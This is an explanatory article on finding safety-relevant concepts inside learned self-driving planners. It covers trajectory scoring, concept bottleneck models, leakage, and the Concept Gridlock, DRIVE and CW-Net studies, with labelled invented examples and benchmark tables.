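# Finding safety-relevant concepts inside self-driving car controllers

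## How a learned driving controller works and what counts as a concept inside it

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes without a person controlling it for part or all of a trip. Its software turns readings from cameras and other sensors into movement. In many of these cars, much of that software is now a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples of driving rather than from written rules. The whole learned network that turns a scene into motion is the car's controller. Engineers can record every number it computes and still not know why the car braked, because the numbers aren't labelled. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in these numbers that represent things a person can name, such as a red light or a stopped vehicle, and test whether those patterns determine what the car does.

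### From separate modules to one network

Engineers have traditionally split driving into perception, planning and control. Perception turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, such as where a cyclist is, where the lane edge is and whether a light is red. In planning, a part of the controller called the planner picks a path for the next few seconds. Control works the steering, accelerator and brake so that the car follows the path. This division makes faults easier to trace. If a car runs a red light that the perception module identified correctly, the engineer knows to look for the fault in planning or control.

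Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, started out with separate modules for separate tasks. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an early industry practice of using one module to detect pedestrians, another to track cars and another to notice when a light turns green, which became unmaintainable as systems grew. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, found modular code much easier to debug but human values very hard to write into it. An end-to-end model replaces the hand-built stages with one network that turns sensor data into a path. Engineers train it by using errors in the path to adjust every layer, back to the ones that first process the camera images.

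Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies that build end-to-end networks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a middle approach. Engineers train the model end to end, but it also produces readable objects and road elements between its parts, and a separate layer checks each proposed path. Waymo's vice president of onboard software told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar. Axios points out that this position suits Waymo, which has the most driverless miles. "End-to-end" describes a way of training, and a network trained that way can still have modules, so the label distinguishes these systems less than the dispute suggests.

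Both designs carry passengers. In September 2026 Tesla had more than 200 robotaxis running without a safety driver and Waymo had more than 4,000 vehicles in 14 cities, according to NDTV Profit's *Tesla Cybercab* (2026). Waymo's extra checks have not caught every error. California's motor vehicle department banned its cars from freeways in November after they entered work zones, and Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market, according to Popa's *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (2026).

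### How a planner scores paths

Many current planners use trajectory scoring, which means they propose many candidate paths, score each one and take the best. A path is a list of future positions at fixed time steps. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately simple planner with a single front camera. It proposes 50 paths, each with 20 positions a quarter of a second apart, so each path covers five seconds.

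Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, set out the steps for a planner that they later ran on a real car:

1. A network H takes in the scene s and turns it into a list of numbers, h = H(s).
2. A generator G proposes k candidate paths, τ₁ to τₖ.
3. Another network, E, combines the scene with each path in turn and produces a new list of numbers for that pairing, zᵢ = E(h, τᵢ).
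4. A final layer R turns each list into a single score, rᵢ = R(zᵢ), which is higher the more the path resembles what a human driver would do in that scene.
5. The planner takes the path with the highest rᵢ, the control software follows it, and the cycle starts again.

Their planner receives a list of objects from a separate perception module. An end-to-end model starts from camera images instead, but it proposes and scores in much the same way.

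The numbers in h and zᵢ are activations, the values a network computes at one of its layers for a given input. Activations change with every scene, while the weights, the multipliers between layers, stay fixed after training. In the planner of Gagvani and colleagues, a list of 384 activations combines the route instruction, the car's recent motion and the evidence from the camera just before the planner proposes its paths. Anything in the image that affects the choice of path must pass through these 384 numbers, so they are a good place to look for concepts.

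Candidate paths can come from a fixed list. *Hydra-MDP* (2024) builds its list by clustering 700,000 recorded paths and keeping the centre of each cluster. Longer lists cover the possible movements more finely. *SparseDriveV2* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that lengthening a Hydra-MDP planner's list from 1,024 paths to 16,384 raised its overall score on a driving benchmark from 85.02 to 87.35, but at 32,768 the computer ran out of memory. The paper's own planner avoids this limit by storing 1,024 path shapes and 256 speed profiles separately. Any shape can be combined with any speed profile, which gives 262,144 paths, and a rough first scoring eliminates most of them. Other planners generate new candidates for each scene. *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes GTRS, a planner that won a driving competition and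 scores 8,192 stored paths along with 100 new ones.

Planners also differ in what the score measures. The one from Gagvani and colleagues predicts how far each path will lie from the path the human driver took, and picks the path with the lowest score. GTRS has several outputs, called heads, which separately predict whether a path avoids collisions, stays on the drivable area, obeys traffic lights, makes progress and so on. During training, software calculates rule-based scores for the stored paths, and the heads learn to predict them. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) uses the same arrangement. Separate heads make the network easier to study, because researchers can investigate what affects the traffic-light score in particular.

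### The right action for the wrong reason

In a hypothetical example, a car is nearing a red light at a junction, where another vehicle has stopped at the line. The planner gives a score of 0.9 to a candidate path that brakes to a halt behind that vehicle and 0.2 to one that rolls on (the scores are invented). The car brakes, so anyone who judges it by its behaviour will be satisfied.

But very different networks could produce that 0.9. In one, the red light raises the score for braking. In another, only the stopped vehicle does, and the car would drive through the same red light if the road ahead were empty. In a third, neither matters much, and the score is high because the car was already slowing. In recorded driving, a car that is slowing usually goes on slowing. Gagvani and colleagues designed their planner with this last shortcut in mind, because earlier researchers had shown that a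 car's past motion alone is enough to do well on some benchmarks. These networks would behave differently if the scene changed a little. One that relies only on the light could hit a vehicle that has broken down at a green light, while one that relies only on the vehicle ahead could follow it through a red light.

There is some evidence of this kind of mix-up in GTRS, a real planner. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, split its activations into simpler components and found one that responds to a car close ahead and also influences the score for obeying traffic lights. They attribute this to the training data, in which a close leading car often means there is a junction or a light. Their calculation used only the ten scenes that activated each component most strongly, and it measured influence on a score. They did not show GTRS running a light because the road ahead was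 clear. Ziady (2026), in *Uber and Wayve team up to launch driverless cars in London*, mentions a CNN investigation that found Waymo cars running red lights, but the cars' movements would not reveal which cue had failed.

### What counts as a concept

A concept is a property of the scene or manoeuvre that a person can name and that the network's activations may encode. Kenny and colleagues, for example, use "Approaching stopped vehicle" and "Close to cyclist". The activations encode a property if some pattern in them goes with it. A certain weighted sum of activations might be high whenever the light is red, for example, and low otherwise. A network may have no pattern for a property that a person can name, such as "school nearby", and it may depend on a pattern that nobody has a word for.

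A concept is safety-relevant if a competent driver would choose a different path depending on whether it holds. A red light is therefore safety-relevant, unlike the paint colour of the car ahead. Motzkus and Bernhard found several components of GTRS that respond to a car in front and differ in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. Braking should depend on distance, but it would be a fault if colour affected it too. Researchers therefore have reason to look for irrelevant concepts as well.

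*Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025) distinguishes explanations built into a model from those added after training. Built-in explanations include written reasons that the model produces while it drives and the concept bottleneck, a layer of named concepts through which the decision must pass. Engineers can instead analyse the trained network without changing it, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features. Building an explanation in may reduce driving accuracy somewhat, and Zablocki warns that written reasons can still fail to match what the network computes. Adding an explanation later doesn't affect the driving, but someone then has to show that the explanation matches the network's computation.

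### Why heat maps fall short

The older way to explain a trained driving model is the heat map. Software estimates how much each pixel in a single image affected the model's output and colours the image accordingly. A simple version calculates how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Heat maps are easy to compute and can reveal problems. For example, a bright patch over the sky would warn that the model may be relying on something irrelevant to driving.

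Motzkus and Bernhard object that these maps show where a model focuses but not what it has learned to represent. In the red-light scene, suppose the map highlights the back of the stopped vehicle. The network might have registered a stationary vehicle, lit brake lights, a shrinking gap, or a cue that usually accompanies red traffic lights, and each would highlight roughly the same pixels. Some concepts, such as poor light or bad weather, have no particular place in the picture. The maps can also mislead about location. With GTRS, the design of the image-processing layers produced high values in the centre of the picture that could mask the real signal, and Zablocki describes such maps in general as "not always faithful". Motzkus and Bernhard still use the maps as one more clue to what a component means once they have isolated it.

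### Three questions to ask of an explanation

If a dashboard reads "stopping: red light", one check is whether the concept, a red light, is really in the scene. This requires only looking at the road or at human labels on a recording. On a test drive by Kenny and colleagues, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone while the explanation pointed to a stopped vehicle that wasn't there.

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it names what produced the decision. The cone explanation did well on this measure, since the planner's scores depended on the concept and the car stopped in the same place after the team removed the cone. The explanation was wrong about the street but apparently right about the planner, which is what an engineer looking for a fault needs. The opposite can also happen. In one scene from Motzkus and Bernhard, GTRS chose to go straight while a component for yellow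 road markings at left turns was highly active. That component lowered the score of the chosen path, so a list of the most active concepts would have wrongly given left-turn markings as a reason for going straight.

The usual way to find out what produced a decision is to change something and run the planner again. Gagvani and colleagues edited a camera image to turn green lights red, keeping the route instruction and the car's past motion the same. The chosen path changed from driving on to a full stop. The edit therefore affected the decision in that scene, but it does not show which activations carried the information about the lights.

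Only a test with people can establish whether an explanation also helps them. Zablocki reports one with two groups of 20, in which a model judged from images whether a car could make a given move. One group was given explanations in the form of altered images that showed what would have changed the model's answer. This group correctly predicted 70% of the model's decisions on new images, against 52% for the group without explanations. The researchers had also planted a flaw in the model that made obstacles on both sides of the road affect its judgement about turning right. Of the people given explanations, 65% found the flaw, while nobody in the other group did. The groups were small and the model was not driving anything, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

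### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

The evidence for an explanation also depends on how researchers test the driving. In an open-loop test, the planner receives a recorded scene and proposes a path, which software compares with the recorded driving. The proposed path doesn't affect the next scene. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay where the traffic doesn't react to you. The planner from Gagvani and colleagues averaged 1.40 metres from the human path on this kind of measure, compared with 1.48 metres for a version of GTRS.

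In such a test of the red-light scene, a planner that plans to go half a metre too far at every step will never hit the vehicle ahead, because each new image comes from a car whose human driver stopped in time. The recording also includes the car's earlier gentle braking, so a planner can predict the stop from past motion while ignoring the light.

In a closed-loop test, the car's choices change the scene it meets next, so half-metre errors add up. These tests can take place in a simulator or on a road. Kenny and colleagues did both, running the real car on a closed course or private lot. Some benchmarks fall between open-loop and closed-loop testing. The one Li and colleagues used for GTRS follows real scenes with synthetic continuations. The best single version of GTRS scored 98.9 for avoiding at-fault collisions in the real scenes, but 91.5 in the synthetic ones. The synthetic images are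 often blurred or distorted, so part of the drop may come from image quality rather than the driving.

The same limits apply when researchers change a feature to see what it does. An open-loop test can show that the change makes one planned path include harder braking, but not whether the car would stop in time or come to a standstill on an empty road a few seconds later. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that all their tests were open-loop.

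## Training a controller to decide through named concepts

In a concept bottleneck, one part of the network scores a list of named concepts, and the part that chooses the action receives only those scores. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) set out the standard form of this design and tested it on knee x-rays and bird photographs. Other researchers later adapted it to driving.

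### Two networks joined by a list

A network g takes the input x, such as a camera image, and computes k concept scores, c = g(x). A second network f, sometimes a single layer, turns the scores into an action, y = f(c). To convert an ordinary network, an engineer resizes one of its layers to output k numbers and trains each number to match one concept. Each training example therefore needs labels for the right action and for which concepts hold in the scene.

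Engineers can train the two parts separately. In that case g learns to predict the concepts from images, while f learns to choose actions from the human labels. But once the system is running, f receives g's imperfect scores, which it never met in training. Training in sequence avoids this mismatch, because f learns from the scores of an already trained g. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to make this sum as small as possible:

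Σᵢ [ L_Y( f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ ) + λ Σⱼ L_C( gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ ) ]

Here i runs over the training examples and j over the concepts. L_Y measures the error in the action, and L_C measures the error in one concept score. The number λ sets the weight of the concept errors relative to the action error. If λ is 0, the result is an ordinary end-to-end model whose middle layer has k numbers that aren't trained to match the concepts. A very large λ amounts to training in sequence.

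The bottleneck reduced accuracy only slightly in the tests by Koh and colleagues. With 112 concepts such as wing colour, their joint model misidentified 19.9% of birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network and about 24% for bottlenecks trained in the other two ways. On the x-rays, all three bottlenecks did at least as well as the ordinary network. The bottlenecks also made fewer errors when the researchers pasted the birds onto unfamiliar backgrounds, about 48% against 63% for the ordinary network. A concept such as "black wing" applies to many species, so it appeared against many backgrounds during training, and the background was less useful for predicting it.

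### Correcting a score by hand

The red-light scene, with a vehicle already stopped at the line, allowed three rival accounts of why the car brakes. Suppose a controller has a concept for each of them: "red light", "stopped vehicle ahead" and "already slowing". In this invented example g gives them scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the last layer multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

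braking score = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.63 + 0.24 + 0.03 = 0.90

The car brakes if the total is above 0.5. The red light contributed 0.63 of the 0.90, so "stopping: red light" is a fair explanation. An engineer can also find a fault from the weights before the car is driven. A vehicle broken down at a green light adds at most 0.4, so the car would not brake for it.

Now suppose the vehicle ahead turns off and low sun washes out the traffic light. The scores fall to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the total is 0.13 and the car drives on. A person who can see that the light is red replaces the first score with 1. Only f has to run again:

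braking score = 0.7 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.70 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.76

The car brakes. An engineer replaying a recorded failure could trace the decision to find out whether the error came from g's output for the scene or f's weighting of it, but nobody could do this from the passenger seat in time.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Separate training gave the best results once all ten were correct, because f had been trained on true concept labels. In a joint model with λ at only 0.01, corrections made the predictions slightly worse. The scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after, so f no longer made its best predictions from the true values.

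Learned control policies can respond to corrections too, at least in simple games. *LICORICE* (2024) reports that correcting an agent's prediction of whether a door was open or closed was enough to change its next action.

### Concept Gridlock

*Driving Through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues, 2024) presents an early concept bottleneck for driving. It predicts the steering angle and the distance to the vehicle ahead, rather than a path. Nobody had to label concepts in the driving images.

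The team asked the language model GPT-3.5 for traffic scenarios to use as concepts, each beginning "a photo of". They started with general requests and then asked about weather, other road users, lane changes, and highway and city driving. They added scene descriptions that people had written for nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and removed duplicates by hand. The full list has 643 entries. GPT-3.5's concepts proved more useful than the human-written ones. With 270 concepts from each source, the distance error on highway recordings was 0.89 metres for GPT-3.5's concepts and 1.77 metres for the human-written ones.

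The team scored the concepts with CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match pictures with captions. One network turns the image into a list of numbers u, and the other turns the concept's sentence into a list v of the same length. The score is the cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is higher when u and v point in more similar directions. Each video frame becomes 643 scores.

A single frame can't show whether a gap is closing, so f has to work on sequences. Echterhoff and colleagues used a Longformer, a network that relates each frame to its neighbours within a window of eight. An extra summary position collects information from the whole sequence, and a small network turns this summary into the prediction. The Longformer also receives the car's past speed, steering angles and distances to the vehicle ahead. These inputs bypass the concepts and could let the network predict a stop from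 the fact that the car was already slowing.

The team trained and tested on two sets of recordings. Comma2k19 is mostly highway commuting in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the team cut its recordings into one-minute sequences at four frames a second. They also used 250 city scenes from nuScenes, each 20 seconds long. All the tests were open-loop. The table gives each model's average errors when it predicted one quantity at a time. GapFormer is an earlier model for cruise control, and the next three rows use the same Longformer with ordinary image features in place of concepts.

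| Model | Highway steering | Highway distance (m) | City steering | City distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GapFormer | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| CLIP image features | 0.03 | 7.95 | 0.57 | 5.46 |
| Vision transformer | 0.06 | 5.23 | 3.75 | 1.31 |
| ResNet | 0.03 | 3.79 | 5.87 | 26.5 |
| All 643 concepts | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.89 | 4.21 |
| 100 random concepts | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The full list did well on highway distance, except with GapFormer, but its highway steering error was more than 20 times that of the best image features. That makes sense if phrases such as "a car in the lane ahead" describe gaps better than they describe the exact curve of a road. A random 100 of the concepts beat the full list everywhere. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that many entries are near-duplicates and that others, such as particular road signs, are too small to make out in a 224-pixel image.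 However, I would not put much weight on the size of the gains.

The city distance error was 1.85 metres with 24 concepts, 0.02 metres with 48, and 0.51 metres with 100. The test set was a tenth of 250 scenes, or only about 25.

Each explanation lists the best-matching concepts. When the car was less than 10 metres behind another vehicle, the lists tended to include "vehicles in close and medium proximity". At more than 50 metres, they included "a clear view" or "at night". The team showed crowdworkers short clips with three concepts each. By majority vote, at least one of the three was correct in 94% of the city clips and 90% of the highway clips. Individual crowdworkers judged all three correct only 23% of the time for city clips and 19% for highway clips.

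This tests whether the concepts match the road scene, not whether they affected the steering, and the Longformer has no simple weights that would show which ones did. The team also looked at the Longformer's attention, the weight it gives to each frame, and saw it jump when a trailer came into view. They propose using such jumps to decide when to show the driver an explanation. But attention is weak evidence about causes. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) cites strong evidence that attention weights do not, in general, faithfully reflect how a model decides.

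### Unstable explanations and the DRIVE fix

An explanation is of little use if it changes when the scene hasn't. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *DRIVE*, tested whether Concept Gridlock's explanations stay stable when they added noise to the images, replaced some concept sentences with synonyms and retrained the model, or added noise to the network's weights. They measured top-k overlap, the share of the k highest-scoring concepts that stay in the top k after the change. For example, if three of the top ten concepts stay in the top ten, the overlap is 0.3.

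| Change | Overlap, Concept Gridlock | Overlap, DRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Image noise, 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Image noise, 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| 10% of concepts reworded | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Weight noise, 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

About two thirds of the top concepts changed under each disturbance. Some of those changes may be harmless, because replacing one entry for pedestrians crossing with another doesn't change the meaning of the list, but the overlap measure counts every replacement as a failure.

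DRIVE fixes this by training the model further with four penalties added to the original loss. Two of them keep the top concepts and the predictions close to those of the original model. The other two keep the concepts and predictions steady when the input changes. The overlap between two sets of top-k concepts changes abruptly when a concept enters or leaves a set, which makes it unsuitable for gradient-based training. Lai and colleagues instead penalise differences between the top concepts' scores. At each training step, they also search for a small disturbance that makes the penalties large and train the model to withstand it.

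The overlap rose, but more than half of the top concepts still changed. The distance error also fell, from 6.26 to 5.87 with image noise of 0.08 and from 19.7 to 8.9 with weight noise of 0.01. The steering results are harder to believe, because DRIVE's error was higher on clean images (2.32) than on noisy ones (0.67). The team's own run of Concept Gridlock also had a distance error of 4.59 on clean images, far above the 0.97 in the original paper, though the two teams may have used different parts of Comma2k19. Finally, DRIVE rewards the model for keeping the original model's top concepts whether or not they ever influenced the driving, so stable concepts aren't necessarily a faithful account of how the model drives.

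### Driving bottlenecks since 2025

More recent systems use shorter lists and human labels. In *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction*, Karuppasamy, Gangisetty and colleagues (2025) predict which of seven manoeuvres a human driver is about to make, from video of the road and of where the driver is looking. Their bottleneck has 17 explanations, such as "a left turn coming ahead", followed by a linear layer with few connections. Adding a plain bottleneck lowered manoeuvre accuracy from 74.8% to 74.1% with one video network and from 72.5% to 67.0% with another. The explanations were much harder to predict, and the best version reached 31% accuracy on them.

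*A Concept-Based Explainable AI Approach to Action Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Iorio, 2025), a master's thesis, first detects road users, their actions and their locations, then uses a second network to predict the car's action from that list. The predictions were right 66% of the time, compared with 64% for an ordinary network that saw one image. But on F1, a measure that exposes poor performance on rare actions, the concept-based method scored 0.19 and the ordinary network 0.29. Another thesis, *Enhancing Interpretability in Autonomous Driving Models* (Peng), generates the concept labels semi-automatically and reports accuracy similar to or better than the original driving model's.

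Karuppasamy et al. and Iorio both classify manoeuvres in recordings, which is very different from choosing a path in traffic. They show that a model with a bottleneck can keep most of its average accuracy, but they don't show that a car could drive safely with one.

### What the list costs

Someone has to choose the concepts before training, and it is hard to know which ones the controller will need. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates part of the choice by picking concepts that matter to the agent's decisions. After simulated human corrections, its agents earned 87% more reward than the alternatives in one simple game, but only 0.5% more in another. Someone still has to supply the candidate concepts.

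Labelling concepts by hand takes a lot of work. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) reports that the Concept-Wrapper Network, which adds a concept layer to a finished planner, used over 15,000 hand-labelled examples for just three concepts in a racing game. Rare situations add to the work because few clips show them. In the 1,568 clips that Karuppasamy and colleagues labelled, the explanation about nearing a junction with a green light occurs only 15 times across going straight, turning left and turning right. Using CLIP avoids the hand labelling, but the explanation then depends on how well CLIP matches captions to images of roads.

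An incomplete list of concepts also hides causes of the controller's decisions. Iorio gave the second network human labels in place of detected concepts, so that every concept was correct. The better of two versions reached an F1 of 0.27, below the 0.29 of the network that received the image directly. The list probably left out something in the image that helped predict the action. A controller with such a gap may drive worse, or it may encode the missing information in the values of the concepts it has.

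### Leakage

Researchers call this smuggling leakage. It occurs when a concept's score carries information that the concept's name does not cover. Suppose a controller has one concept, "red light", and its designers forgot pedestrians. After joint training it might produce these invented scores, with f braking whenever the score is above 0.2:

| Scene | "Red light" score | Rounded to yes or no | Action |
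|---|---|---|---|
| Green light, empty crossing | 0.02 | No | Drive on |
| Green light, pedestrian stepping out | 0.30 | No | Brake |
| Red light | 0.95 | Yes | Brake |

The concept's scores are correct in all three scenes when rounded to yes or no, so it would pass an accuracy check. But the score of 0.30 indicates the pedestrian. If an engineer saw the green light and set the score to 0 to match it, the car would drive at the pedestrian.

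Mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another, can be used to measure the leak. If the three scenes are equally common, the score reveals all 0.92 bits of information about whether the car brakes, while the true answer to "is the light red?" reveals only 0.25 bits. Espinosa Zarlenga calls the difference, 0.67 bits, task leakage. A score can also leak information about another concept on the list.

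The driving model from Karuppasamy and colleagues shows signs of the same problem. With λ at 0.1, it predicted 74.3% of manoeuvres correctly but only 5.7% of explanations. Its 17 numbers held enough information to predict most manoeuvres, but their names were mostly wrong. Increasing λ to 0.5 raised explanation accuracy to 28.3% and lowered manoeuvre accuracy by about one point.

Training the parts in sequence does not always prevent leakage, even though g then has no reason to encode anything about the action. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that with one concept, joint training predicted more than the true concept allowed, while separate and sequential training did not. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage after sequential training too. They trained g to recognise the handwritten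 digits 4 and 5 on images that contained neither, and then trained f to tell odd digits from even ones using those two scores. The scores gave 69% accuracy, where true labels would have given 50%, no better than guessing. A shape slightly more like a 4 gets a slightly higher score for 4, so the scores contain some information about which digit it is.

Rounding each score to 0 or 1 before passing it to f removes most of this fine detail. In the pedestrian example, it would also remove the only signal that makes the car brake, so the designers would have to add the missing concept too. Mahinpei and colleagues found that rounded scores can also leak, since even a modest number of them for random, meaningless concepts can capture more about the data than one might expect. They also tried adding an unnamed slot for a missing concept, but the slot did not reliably capture it. Making the scores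 uncorrelated did not stop the leakage either, because uncorrelated numbers can still depend on each other. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes another approach, which penalises any information in a score beyond its concept.

Measuring leakage helps, but a low score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and one scored almost zero because it ignored its concepts and predicted the answer from the image. Its concepts therefore did not explain its answers.

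Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so some leakage is worth keeping if corrections still work. In one test, a bird classifier used 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed numbers. Training penalized mistakes that remained after the true concept values replaced the predicted ones, which taught f to respond to corrections. The classifier identified 73% of birds, while a separately trained model with only the 22 concepts identified 48%. The two models used the concepts in much the same way. On average, they shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs for each species.

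In the pedestrian example, this design could encode the pedestrian in an unnamed number, and then setting "red light" to 0 would no longer stop the car from braking. That is clearly better than a car that ignores pedestrians because nobody listed them. But the reason for braking would still have no name on the dashboard, and the unnamed numbers could encode a dangerous shortcut just as easily as a pedestrian.

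## Adding a concept layer to a planner that is already trained

Concept Gridlock and DRIVE ran only on recordings, and their designers built the concepts in from the start. A company with a working planner won't want to start over. Researchers at MIT and Motional, a robotaxi developer, created the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which adds named concepts to a planner that is already trained, and they ran it on a real car.

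Kenny and colleagues released a preprint of the study in November 2024, and *Nature* published the final paper on 2 September 2026. Both versions give the same average figures for how well CW-Net recognises its concepts, but the studies with people differ, and the *Nature* paper leaves out one of the preprint's road cases.

### A forerunner built on example situations

CW-Net grew out of the Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net), which Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023) presented in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*. PW-Net wraps around an agent that has already learned a task by trial and error. It makes the agent decide by comparing its current situation with prototypes, example situations that a person picked. In a simple racing game, the prototypes showed a left turn, a right turn, accelerating and braking, according to the project description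 in Ecosyste.ms' *Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)*.

Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, write out the steps. The agent's original encoder, which stays unchanged, turns the situation into a list of numbers z. For each action i and prototype j, a small trainable layer converts z into a new list zᵢⱼ, and a formula measures how close that list is to the prototype pᵢⱼ:

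sim(zᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ) = log [ ((zᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ)² + 1) / ((zᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ)² + ε) ]

The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 0.01 gives a similarity of about 4.6, while a squared distance of 4 gives only 0.2, so close matches count far more than distant ones. The strength of each action is a weighted sum of its similarities. People set both the prototypes and the weights by hand, so only the small layers have to learn, which they do by copying the original agent's actions.

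In tests by Borzillo and colleagues, the wrapped agent averaged 218.57 points in the racing game, against 218.41 for the original. It scored slightly lower in Pong, with 10.72 against 11.94. In a user study by Kenny, Tucker and Shah, PW-Net gave people a better sense of when to trust the agent than standard explanations did.

PW-Net's weak point is that people pick its prototypes by hand. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) argue that this is costly, hard to scale and inconsistent from one environment to the next. But learning the prototypes isn't simple either. When Borzillo and colleagues made PW-Net's prototypes and weights trainable, its racing score fell to 112, and they needed a more elaborate design to get back to 219. Vamshi and Yang instead first train a small network that groups situations by the action the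 agent took, and pick the real situation nearest to the centre of each group. They then train PW-Net with those examples fixed. Their first results match those of the hand-picked version.

CW-Net learns each concept, such as approaching a stopped vehicle, from a large set of labelled driving scenarios rather than from prototypes. This avoids the need to find one perfect example of each concept, but someone has to supply the labels.

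### Replacing the last layer

Motional's planner is the trajectory-scoring planner described earlier, in which H encodes the scene, G proposes paths, E computes activations zᵢ for each path and R scores the paths. The team trained it on 80 hours of expert human driving. It scores 146 paths per scene, 143 from a rule-based generator and three from a traffic-prediction network.

CW-Net keeps H, G and E exactly as they were and removes R. From there the steps are:

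1. A concept classifier C turns the activations for each path into a short list of concept scores, cᵢ = C(zᵢ).
2. A new scoring layer R′ receives only that list and gives the path its score, r′ᵢ = R′(cᵢ).
3. The planner takes the path with the highest r′ᵢ.
4. The dashboard shows the concept scores of the winning path as percentages.

C and R′ are both small networks with several layers. Unlike the braking example, with its weights of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, R′ has no single weight per concept that an engineer could read off. A high score for one concept may affect the output of R′ only when the score for another is also high.

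The team trained C and R′ together, with two errors to reduce. One is the mismatch between the concept scores and the labels:

L_concept = (1/2k) Σᵢ [ (1/M₁) Σⱼ L_CCE(cᵢⱼ, ĉᵢⱼ) + (1/M₂) Σₗ L_BCE(cᵢₗ, ĉᵢₗ) ]

Here k is the number of paths. The term L_CCE covers the M₁ concepts that exclude each other, such as turning left and turning right. L_BCE covers the M₂ concepts that get a separate yes or no, such as being at an intersection. The other error, L_trajectory, is large when R′ prefers a different path from the one the old planner chose. The total gives them equal weight:

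L_total = ½ (L_concept + L_trajectory)

L_trajectory trains CW-Net to match the original planner's trajectory, not the human driver's. If the original planner would have hit something, CW-Net learns to do the same. That's sensible for a method meant to explain a planner, but it also means that L_trajectory doesn't train CW-Net to drive better than the original.

Kenny and colleagues trained on two datasets with different concept lists. The datasets gave between 73 million and 438 million training examples, counting each of the 146 paths separately.

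| What the concept describes | List for 500,000 scenarios | List for 3 million scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| The car's own movement | Left, right, straight, stop, slow | Stop, slow (1–2 metres a second), fast (above 2) |
| The road | Intersection | Intersection, stop sign, traffic light, pickup and drop-off zone |
| Other road users | Approaching stopped vehicle, close to another vehicle (within 3 metres) | Close to pedestrian, close to cyclist, following another vehicle |

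Neither list is enough to determine why the car brakes in the red-light scene. The shorter list includes a stopped vehicle but no traffic light. The longer one includes a traffic light, but that label only means that a light of any colour is nearby.

### The same driving, with the same faults

The team tested the original planner on nuPlan, a large public benchmark of recorded driving, using closed-loop simulation. The *Nature* paper gives these results:

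| Measure | Following a lane or slowing from high speed | Starting from a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered, relative to the human driver | Over 93% | 74% |
| Runs without a collision | Over 90% | 81% |
| Distance from the human path after five seconds | Under 1 metre | 1.2 metres |

CW-Net's results differed by less than 1% on every measure from those of the same planner before the concept layer was added. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, mistakenly describes this as the gap between CW-Net and top driving algorithms. The original planner was competitive with the leading entries in the nuPlan challenge, but it collided in 19 of every 100 starts, far too often for use on the road. Tomov, who works at Motional and is a senior author of the study, calls it an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps". Those gaps helped the study, because a planner that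 rarely behaved oddly would have left little to explain.

### Three stops on a test track

A safety driver, a support engineer and a researcher rode in the car on a private track. The dashboard showed a map with the detected objects, the planned path and the concept percentages. The researchers set only a rough plan for each day and waited for the car to do something surprising. When it did, they recorded what the driver thought before and after looking at the concepts.

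The planner controlled the car through Lab2Car, software that Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Lab2Car* so that experimental planners could run safely on real vehicles. Lab2Car takes the planned path as a rough guide, works out where the car may be at each moment without leaving the road or hitting anything, and computes a smooth path within those limits. This can change the driving a great deal. In simulations with a different learned planner, adding the limits for obstacles cut front collisions from 0.057 to 0.008 per scenario and the average distance covered from 215 metres to 136. So when a car running Lab2Car stops, the planner may not be the cause.

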